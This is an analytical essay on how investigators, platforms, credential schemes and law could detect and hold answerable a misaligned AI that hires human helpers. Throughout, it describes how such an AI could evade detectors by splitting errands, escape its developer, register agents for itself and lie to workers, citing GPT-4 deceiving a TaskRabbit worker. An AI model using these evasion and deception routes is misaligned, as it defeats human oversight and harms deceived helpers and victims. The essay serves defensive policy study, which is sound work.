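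Similarity networks find people who do the same thing, so they can miss helpers who each carry out a different part of a plan. A photograph, a phone call, a delivery of chairs and a box from a bakery have little wording in common. An investigator could instead compare place and time, which Pacheco and colleagues list as possible traces, and the bandstand would then connect most of the errands. If one helper rents a server and another opens a bank account, they share no place, and the investigator has to rely on money, devices or messages.

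### Ranking accounts by their friends

Social networks have another way to look for Sybil attacks, which uses the pattern of friendships. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a system called SybilRank for Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. They assume that fake accounts can befriend one another freely but persuade few real people to accept them. SybilRank works as follows:

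1. Staff check a small number of accounts by hand, pick genuine ones from many different communities, and divide a fixed amount of "trust" among them.
2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and collects what its friends send.
3. The process stops after a few rounds, before the trust has spread evenly.
4. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Staff inspect them from the bottom up.

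In symbols, the trust of account *v* after round *i* is

*T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*)

where the sum runs over *v*'s friends *u*, and deg(*u*) is how many friends *u* has.

Cao and colleagues give an example with five real accounts, four fake ones and a single friendship between the two groups. They put 648 units of trust on two of the real accounts. After four rounds of spreading trust between friends, the real accounts hold 550 units and the fakes 98. Every real account has at least 30 units per friend, and no fake has more than 18. After more than 50 rounds, every account would have 27 units per friend, so the ranking would be worthless. Stopping early works because trust takes time to reach the fakes through the one friendship.

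When SybilRank ranked accounts on Tuenti's network of 11 million, staff found that all of the sampled accounts in the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000. Until then staff had inspected accounts that users reported, and only about 5% of those were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding the 180,000 fakes in the lowest 200,000 accounts through user reports would have taken 10,300 hours of work instead of 570.

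### Why real people defeat the ranking

Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes on Tuenti dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues explain that fakes with many real friends can rank high. In their simulations, they connected 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts through only 1,500 friendships, or 0.3 per fake. A randomly chosen real account then ranked above a randomly chosen fake only 70% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing.

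Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of fakes that SybilRank ranks above real users grows at most in proportion to *g* log *n*, where *g* is the number of friendships between fakes and real users and *n* is the number of accounts. This limit is useful when an attacker has 5,000 fakes and 50 such friendships. But if 20 human helpers each have 200 real friends, *g* is 4,000, and a limit in the thousands doesn't constrain a group of 20. SybilRank would correctly place the helpers among the genuine users, because they are real people.

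Later systems deal better with fake accounts that make friends, but not with human helpers. Attackers can befriend many real users with simple tricks, so *Íntegro* (2017) predicts which users are likely to fall for them and gives less weight to their friendships. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank on Tuenti. *SybilEdge*, which *Friend or Faux* (2020) tested on Facebook, uses people's responses to an account's friend requests and reached an AUC above 0.9 on new accounts. These responses don't expose a helper, whose friends accepted them years before the AI recruited them.

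Friendships can still expose helpers who recruit one another, as the men behind the Leyton fire did, but an AI that approaches each helper separately leaves no such links between them.

### Mule accounts in Indian bank data

Banks have more practice at finding real people who are acting for someone else, because money mules usually open accounts in their own names. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used five years of Indian retail banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. The study could score 94,063 accounts, of which 2.6% belonged to confirmed mules.

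Their model treats each account, transaction, customer, address, postal code and counterparty (the other side of a payment) as a point in a network. To score an account, it gathers information from points up to three links away. These include the account's own transactions and address, then the counterparties and other accounts at that address, and then the activity around those. For each mule, the model used only records from before the day investigators flagged the account.

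| Method | Mules found, of 373 | Honest accounts flagged, of 13,737 | Mules among its top 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network model | 337 | 68 | 92 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 98 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 99 |

LightGBM and XGBoost, two standard methods, used each account's own history but no information about its neighbours. They did slightly better than the network model for a team with time to review only 100 accounts. The network model was better at finding the less obvious mules, which are the ones a careful organiser would try to use.

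The results overstate how well the model would work in practice. About one account in 38 was a mule, which is probably far more than in a bank's whole customer base. If one in 1,000 were a mule, the same error rates would give about 900 correct alerts and 4,900 wrong ones per million accounts, so only 15% of alerts would be correct, compared with 83% in the test. The model also scored mules on the day before investigators finished, which is easier than detecting them months earlier.

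Ahmad and Deodhar note that they had to label an account honest unless someone had caught it, so their model learned to treat undetected rings as normal. An AI's helpers would start out undetected, and so would be labelled honest. Helpers who just spent their wages would also look far less like mules than the confirmed mules did.

### When an AI writes the messages

Organisers have long tried to vary their accounts' behaviour, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts now adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities. With a language model, this takes almost no effort.

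*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by planting artificial campaigns in real data from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels that published ordinary posts as cover and pushed one invented story. The researchers knew which channels they had added, so they could count both misses and false alarms.

| What the detector compares | AUC on campaigns that leave the signal | AUC on campaigns that vary it |
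|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting within the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning of the posts | 1.00, at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94, at one vaguer post a day |

The detector for shared links was also perfect until the campaign left out the links. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It matched Russian posts with English ones and found every campaign that posted four times a day.

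The scores for the quieter campaigns look high but are of little practical use. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, one campaign channel or none. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of ordinary ones. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because outlets that repeat the same agencies resemble a campaign.

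These campaigns shared a message, but if an AI hires people for unrelated errands, a detector that looks for similar meaning will find nothing.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model played every channel. All the detectors failed, even against campaigns that the comparison of meaning had found perfectly in the real data. They failed mostly because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. That similarity is mainly a fault of the simulation, but posts on real platforms may also become more alike if more people let the same few models write them.

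An AI might also coordinate accounts without sending them orders. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate among 40 ordinary users, also played by AI. Agents that knew only which accounts were their allies coordinated almost as strongly as agents that regularly discussed strategy and voted on it. An investigator might therefore find no plan to intercept. But the allied agents, which had not been told to hide their coordination, formed dense clusters and reshared the same posts, and similarity networks detect this behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous networks of this kind are in wide use.

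### Eighteen real cases and a thousand false alarms

Even an accurate detector struggles when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 groups of linked accounts, and 20 of them have a hidden principal. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

True alarms: 20 × 0.9 = 18
False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
Share of alarms that are right: 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

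Reviewing 1,018 groups is possible but slow. Tuenti's staff could work with user reports that were right only 5% of the time because they got through 250 to 350 an hour. Reviewers can often spot a fake profile at a glance, but they can't tell that quickly whether a group of real people has a hidden organiser. If each group takes a day to investigate, the list would take four or five people a year, and they would have to question about a thousand innocent groups.

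A second signal helps if it is independent of the first. If investigators also require shared funding, and this test has the same error rates, 16 of the 18 true alarms remain but only one false alarm does, so 94% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, innocent groups flagged by one test are often flagged by the other. For example, the staff of a small company work the same hours and receive their wages from the same account. If 20% of the false alarms also meet the funding test, 200 remain alongside the 16 true ones, and under 8% of the remaining alarms are correct.

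Published error rates may also be too optimistic. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that bot-detection benchmarks often inflate performance by comparing bots with randomly chosen ordinary users. It recommends testing against honest users who post as often as bots do. A fair test for detecting hidden organisers would likewise use honest groups that also coordinate, such as charities, family firms and fan clubs.

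### The model provider's logs

A similarity network can show that accounts belong together without showing who runs them. The company whose AI model wrote their posts may be able to trace those posts to a single user account. In one covert influence operation, six accounts on X posted texts that matched a batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's records linked posts that may have looked unrelated on X.

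On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published a case that is much closer to an AI with human helpers. Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person. The people they recruited in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports, and seem not to have known whom they worked for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the centre appeared in internal reports that the operators had generated with ChatGPT.

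Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by these employees. A search for machine-written or repeated text would therefore have found little, and the employees could have passed any identity check. The operators' own paperwork exposed them, though it was not entirely trustworthy, since they had also asked ChatGPT for incidents they could falsely take credit for.

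A misaligned AI could write its own reports without asking ChatGPT. But if it runs on its developer's servers, its messages to helpers may be the best evidence that their tasks are connected. One log could contain both the request for twelve chairs and the request for the box from the bakery, even if the AI worded each request differently. The developer would have to check the logs and keep them where the AI can't alter them.

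Logs are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who increasingly use several companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI banned accounts in August 2026 that promoted the think tank, but that the articles on the think tank's website had not come from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of real academics' work.

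Some organisers try to avoid detection by social networks but overlook the model provider. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* describes operators who planned to manage their accounts separately so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. They used ChatGPT to polish the plan, and OpenAI read it there. A capable AI would be less likely to make this mistake.

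### Sharing data between banks and platforms

A bank sees payments, a gig platform sees jobs, and a model provider sees conversations, so each may see too little to recognise a hidden organiser. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes the same problem with money mules, where methods that follow networks need the full set of transactions, which is often impossible to assemble when each institution holds only its own.

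Several countries let institutions share some of what they know. India's Suspect Registry has circulated more than two million mule accounts to participating institutions, according to Ahmad and Deodhar. These are "first-layer" accounts, which receive money directly from a fraud, so the registry depends on someone discovering the fraud. Section 314(b) of the US Patriot Act protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering with one another. In Singapore, six large banks have exchanged information about suspicious customers through a platform called COSMIC since April 2024.

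Schemes that connect banks with online platforms are newer. In 2024 Meta began taking scam reports directly from British banks, and said that a pilot led it to remove about 20,000 accounts linked to concert ticket fraud. Adding model providers would bring in people's conversations with the models, but these would be the most private data involved.

The main objection is that such schemes put innocent people under surveillance and spread mistakes. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to let banks monitor payments jointly would lead to mass surveillance. A false alarm at one bank can also lead all the banks to close a customer's accounts. At the 0.5% false alarm rate in the Indian study, a bank with ten million customers would report about 50,000 honest people to its competitors.

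Supporters reply that institutions can greatly limit what they share. Singapore's banks may exchange details only when a customer's behaviour crosses set thresholds. Cryptographic matching can let a bank and a platform learn which wallet addresses or devices appear in both their records without revealing the rest. Entries can expire, and customers can have a right to appeal.

These safeguards answer much of the objection, but thresholds work poorly against an AI that divides its work well, because no single helper looks suspicious enough to cross them. Cryptographic matching avoids this problem, but it also links everyone who uses the same library computer, and false alarms again outnumber real cases.

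Sharing records is easier to justify after one helper has come forward. Suppose a helper tells the police about a client, and the client's wallet, messages and job postings lead to 200 other people, of whom five are also helpers. If the detector from the earlier example has the same error rates for individuals, it flags four or five of the helpers and wrongly flags 0.2 people on average, so about 96% of its alarms are right. The banks and platforms would have to open the records of 200 people instead of millions, and a court could approve the request.

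## Making a person answerable for an AI agent's actions

Shared records can lead the police from one helper to the others, but if an AI gave the orders, there is nobody at the top of the chain to fine or imprison. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to link every AI agent to a person. Some schemes prove that a human is behind the agent. Others also make it possible to identify a person and hold them liable when the agent does harm.

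Suppose a woman tells her agent to rent a marquee for a garden party. The agent finds a small firm on a rental site that accepts personhood credentials, proves that a real person has given it the job, and pays in a stablecoin. It then enters the wrong delivery address, and the marquee disappears, losing the firm €1,200. The site can ban the woman's pseudonym, but the firm has nobody to sue, because the credential is designed to keep her name from both the site and the firm.

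A company can be answerable for an AI agent's actions without anyone proving that a human is behind the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity. The passenger needed no credential to win because he knew whose website he was using.

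### Three linked tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a delegation credential that would let a service verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action. They build it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. For the marquee, it would work like this:

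1. The woman logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or her employer's login system. The provider issues a **user ID token**, a signed record with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The **agent ID token** contains a unique identifier for the agent and can also list its abilities, its known weaknesses and its links to other AI systems. A company that supplies agents could register them automatically.
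3. She signs a **delegation token**, which refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when. It also gives an address where services can find out whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the rental site. The site verifies them with the provider and compares the order with the permissions.
5. If she changes her mind, she revokes the delegation, and the site refuses the agent's next request.

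In symbols, the delegation token is

*D* = Sign(H(*U*), H(*A*), *scope*, *expiry*, *revocation address*)

*U* is the user's token, *A* is the agent's token, and H is a one-way function like the one in a personhood credential. Any change to *U* or *A* changes the result of H, so nobody can transfer the delegation to a different agent. Only the woman's key can produce the signature.

Revoking an agent's token works only if the site checks for revocation. If a token lasts an hour and the site checks only its expiry time, an agent that places one order a minute could place up to 60 more orders after its user revokes the token. With a token that lasts a day, it could place up to 1,440.

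The scheme also identifies a person only as reliably as the identity provider does. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a strong digital identity. The marquee firm could not identify someone from an email account opened under a false name, but a bank login would lead it to a customer whose passport the bank has seen.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The proposal's most useful protection against a misaligned AI is the scope, which limits what the agent may do. Telling the agent what not to do is unreliable, because it can misread the instructions, a third party can trick it into ignoring them, and a misaligned agent may choose to ignore them. South and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to enforce the limits. The user writes, say, that the agent may change files for one project but must not open the financial folders. A language model translates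 this into a formal list of permissions, the user approves the list, and the computer system blocks anything else the agent tries to do.

Limiting an agent's scope works best for things that software can list, such as folders, accounts and sums of money. It is much harder to write a rule that covers a whole task. A scope that allows an agent to hire people for up to €50 each permits the errands for a birthday lunch, but it also permits errands that together serve a harmful purpose. Spending limits need to cover the total, because an agent limited only to €200 per purchase can spend €10,000 in 50 purchases.

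The system can ask the user about doubtful requests, but people who receive many such questions start to approve them without reading. Suppose a user rejects a harmful request nine times out of ten, independently each time. An agent that asks ten times gets at least one approval with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A careful system would count the refusals and suspend an agent that kept asking.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the other party to a transaction often has to enforce the agent's limits. The rental site has to read the token and refuse an order outside the token's scope. The law gives the site some reason to do so. When an agent exceeds its instructions, its principal can still be liable if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission, but a seller who has received a token stating the limits can hardly claim to have thought so. In 49 American states, the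 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives a similar reason. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught.

### Identifying the agent itself

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier would come with a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it. A digital signature would stop others from forging an ID, and a further safeguard would tie the ID to the instance's output so that another agent couldn't use it.

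They illustrate the links with a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to organise fraudulent calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents with different AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the callers to the original agent, and its provider's logs lead them to the user. If an AI hired its helpers through many separate agents, the same links would connect jobs that look unrelated.

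The ID need not name the user, and Chan and colleagues think it should do so only where the stakes are high. Its main use is to let a victim find out which company can switch the agent off. This would help even when the user has done nothing wrong and doesn't know what the agent is doing.

The links between an agent and its user are easy to break. A user who copies a conversation into a new session creates an instance with no recorded parent, and an agent could do the same. Someone running a model on their own computer has no provider to issue an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should be traceable to a user and how businesses that deal with agents could enforce its use.

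### World's credential for agents

The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials included a way to vouch for agents without naming anyone. An agent would prove that it acts for some credential holder, and a service could suspend that holder for ignoring harm the agent had caused. The service could also see when two agents belong to the same person, which would expose an auction seller whose agents bid up the price of his own goods. Using the credential could be voluntary, since honest people would want their agents to show it, and others would become wary of agents that didn't.

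World has turned this idea into a product called AgentKit, also called World ID for Agents. It lets a person delegate proofs about themselves to an agent, which can then present them to another company's platform. World released it as a beta in March 2026, together with the x402 payment protocol. On 18 October, World included AgentKit in a set of products for banks and other financial firms, alongside its identity app and its check on Zoom callers, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026).

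Few firms have adopted the agent version of World ID. The announcement listed OpenExchange, Bain Capital, VanEck Funds, Pantera Capital and Outtake as "design partners" that will "explore" how the technology could support financial services. It named no bank that uses the product and gave no price. According to Biometric Update's *World raises $52.5M as investors back proof-of-human infrastructure for AI*, Pantera had led World's $52.5 million fundraising in July and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm had taken part, so two of the five partners have a financial interest in the product's success. World ID's existing customers use it mostly to verify people, so their use is weak evidence of demand for the agent version.

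The Indian Express reports that the partners' offices will get Orbs so that employees can enrol. This could fill the gap in the most prominent example, because World doesn't know an employee's name, but the employer does and could record which employee is behind each agent. A bank that deals with strangers' agents has no such record.

Other companies are building rival systems. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, announced an ID tool and a wallet for agents in August 2026. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents pass data securely to shops. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force was working on an OAuth extension for agents, according to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI spurs investment but raises big authentication questions* (2025).

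| Scheme | What a service learns | What a victim can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Which user signed, for which agent, within what limits | Sue the user, if the identity provider knows who they are |
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Which running copy of which system, and its links to others | Ask the provider to stop the agent, and perhaps to name the user |
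| Personhood credential | That some real person is behind the agent | Ask the service to ban that person |
| World ID for Agents | The proofs that a person has delegated | Depends on the proofs, since an Orb scan gives no name |

### No principal, a broken limit or a willing signer

An AI that has copied itself to a server without its developer's knowledge has no principal to sign a delegation for it, and it can't forge a signature. But it can leave out the credential and use the ordinary website as if it were a person. A rule that agents must show a credential therefore depends on recognising agents, which bot detectors do badly. To close this gap, the site would have to ask every visitor for either a delegation or proof of personhood or identity.

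Delegation credentials are more effective when a misaligned agent still works for a real user. For example, the coding assistant that hires people without its user's knowledge might have a delegation that covers only one software project. If the hiring platform checks that scope, it refuses the job. This scope check is the most valuable thing the credentials add to the checks in earlier sections, because the platform doesn't have to judge the AI's purpose. It fails if the user has signed a broad delegation to save time, as people often do when an app asks for permissions.

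A willing signer defeats the scheme more thoroughly. The helper registers the AI as their agent, signs a broad set of permissions for it and renews them whenever they expire. The helper is the principal on paper, but the AI gives the instructions. The signature is genuine whoever is in charge, so no cryptographic check can detect the difference. The police would still have the helper's name, as they would if the helper had rented out an account.

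The identity provider is another weak point. South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers for their own agents. This would be convenient for users, but a misaligned model that gained control of its developer's systems might be able to register agents for itself. An outside provider would be safer, but it could see which services everyone's agents visit.

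### If services refuse agents without a credential

If hiring platforms, exchanges and server companies could reliably recognise agents, and all refused those without a delegation from an identified person, an AI with no principal would have to find people to sign for it. As with rented accounts, each signer would add to its costs and to the risk that somebody goes to the police. Refusing requests outside an agent's scope would also warn its user or developer that something was wrong.

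If every service refused agents without IDs, however, people who run agents on their own computers would lose access unless they could get credentials easily. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for agent IDs. But a certificate that software can obtain in seconds doesn't show that a person will answer for the agent. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

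They would focus on large payments and on services through which an AI can contact or hire people. RentAHuman would be an obvious place to start, since its server can already detect many postings that come from programs.

### Who is liable when an agent gives the orders

Once the police have found a helper, they need to identify a law that the helper has broken. Krook examines this question under English law for "taskers", people an AI agent hires through a gig platform.

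English law has long dealt with organisers who use unwitting people to commit crimes. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. His wife was an innocent agent, someone who carries out the physical act of a crime without the knowledge that would make them guilty. The law treats the person who used them as the perpetrator.

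If an AI takes Saunders's place, there is no perpetrator to convict, because the AI has no legal personality and, in law, no guilty mind. A tasker who knew nothing is also innocent. A tasker who knew at least the essential facts of the crime is guilty as an accessory, even if nobody can prosecute the organiser, and one who deliberately avoided asking questions may be guilty too.

Krook works through five scenarios. In the one closest to a misaligned AI, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr to register the company and organise meetings.

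| Scenario | Is the user liable? | Is the developer liable? | Is the tasker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime its user never wanted | No | No | If they knew |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | If they knew or avoided knowing |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If they knew or avoided knowing |
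| Many agents direct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Adding the AI as a fourth party gives 20 combinations of party and scenario. Krook counts one with clear liability, ten where liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine with none. Five of those nine involve the AI, which no court can try in any scenario, so the total makes the gap look larger than it is. Without the AI, four of 15 combinations have no liability. The misaligned agent still produces the worst result, because a court could convict only a tasker who knew about the crime, and a careful AI wouldn't tell its taskers.

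Two of his points rest on older law. He suggests that a user who foresaw a worse crime as a possibility can be liable for it, but the Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016. It now requires intent, for which foresight is only evidence, so users are harder to convict. He also writes that taskers go free if the planned crime never happens. Since 2008, however, it has been an offence to assist a crime that one believes will take place, so a tasker who knowingly buys equipment for a robbery can be guilty even if the robbery never happens.

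### Reforms for users and developers

Krook wants users and taskers to be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, where the risk is common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, though he admits this could apply to researchers. For developers, he borrows an Australian doctrine that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so a firm with no serious safety testing could count as reckless. He adds strict liability for harm to society as a whole, modelled on the rules for chemical leaks.

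He also compares the user with the keeper of a dangerous animal. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, a tiger's keeper is liable for the damage it does even if it has never hurt anyone before, whereas a dog's owner is usually liable without fault only if they knew of the danger. The user's liability would therefore depend largely on whether a court saw an AI agent as more like a tiger or a dog. The Act also keeps the last keeper of an escaped animal responsible until somebody else becomes its keeper. A similar rule for AI would make the last person or company to run an escaped system answerable for it, giving them a strong reason to report the escape quickly.

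Krook rejects punishing the AI itself because a banned agent can return as a new instance with a new ID. For the same reason, he doubts that IDs alone would deter anything. He is more interested in a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation". The corporation would sign contracts and hold money, and a court could fine or bankrupt it. If an AI pays its helpers, losing its money would obstruct it more than a prison sentence for one of them. But an AI with no principal could avoid the corporation and keep its money in its own wallet.

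### Objections to strict liability for taskers

Taskers could be made strictly liable because they may be the only people the authorities can reach. Krook expects that when the user is unknown, the police will want to find a way to hold the tasker responsible. Strict liability would also stop taskers from avoiding liability by not asking questions.

The most obvious objection to holding helpers liable is that it punishes people who could not have known better. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that a freelancer who registers a company passes background checks because the work is lawful. Similarly, if a man hired to carry twelve chairs to a bandstand asks what they are for, the AI can falsely say they are for a birthday. The threat of liability won't help him avoid causing harm if asking questions doesn't reveal the AI's real purpose.

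The worker also can't afford the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that one job in 10,000 contributes to harm worth $50,000. The harm averages $5 a job, which a platform could add to its fee and use to buy insurance. A worker who earned $70 and happened to do the harmful job would owe $50,000. The platform can also see the client's other postings and refuse the client, so strict liability would do more good if it applied to the platform.

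If an AI needs secrecy, the most important effect of strict liability is on whether its human helpers report what they did. A tasker who reads about a crime and realises that he unknowingly helped can now go to the police safely, because he didn't know. Under strict liability, he would be confessing to an offence. The rule might deter some recruits, but deceived recruits don't think they are taking a risk. The police could therefore lose more witnesses than the AI loses helpers.

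A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Krook thinks courts may come to expect reasonable care from taskers who deal with AI agents, so a tasker who accepted a huge transfer of money without checking would be negligent. Legislators could protect taskers who report promptly, as British money-laundering law protects people who come forward as soon as they become suspicious.

### Duties to disclose an AI

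A tasker can take more care if he knows that the client is an AI. Several laws now require some form of disclosure.

| Law | In force | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Not to use a bot that hides what it is in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI law | May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | A business must disclose generative AI when a consumer clearly asks |
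| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Operators must tell users who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |

None of these laws perfectly fits the case of the TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. Utah's law protects consumers, and he was selling a service. California's bot law might cover him because the lie helped bring about a sale, but it applies to a person who uses a bot intending to mislead, and there may be no such person if the AI decided to lie. The EU's duty is the best match because it falls on the provider and doesn't depend on anyone's intention. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

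A misaligned AI would break these disclosure rules whenever a lie was useful, and a worker can't tell from a message whether its sender followed them. Chan and colleagues add that a person who learns they are dealing with an AI still doesn't know which one, or whom to complain to. Disclosure also does little to stop sympathisers from helping an AI. Jaswant Singh Chail and the users who spread chatbot personas on Reddit knew they were talking to software.

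The EU duty is more useful as a reason for developers to test their models. A company that could be fined when its agent poses as a human has to check whether it does, and catching the agent lying about being a robot may reveal a more general willingness to deceive people. The duty can't restrain an AI that has escaped its provider, or a model that a helper runs at home and instructs to pose as a person.
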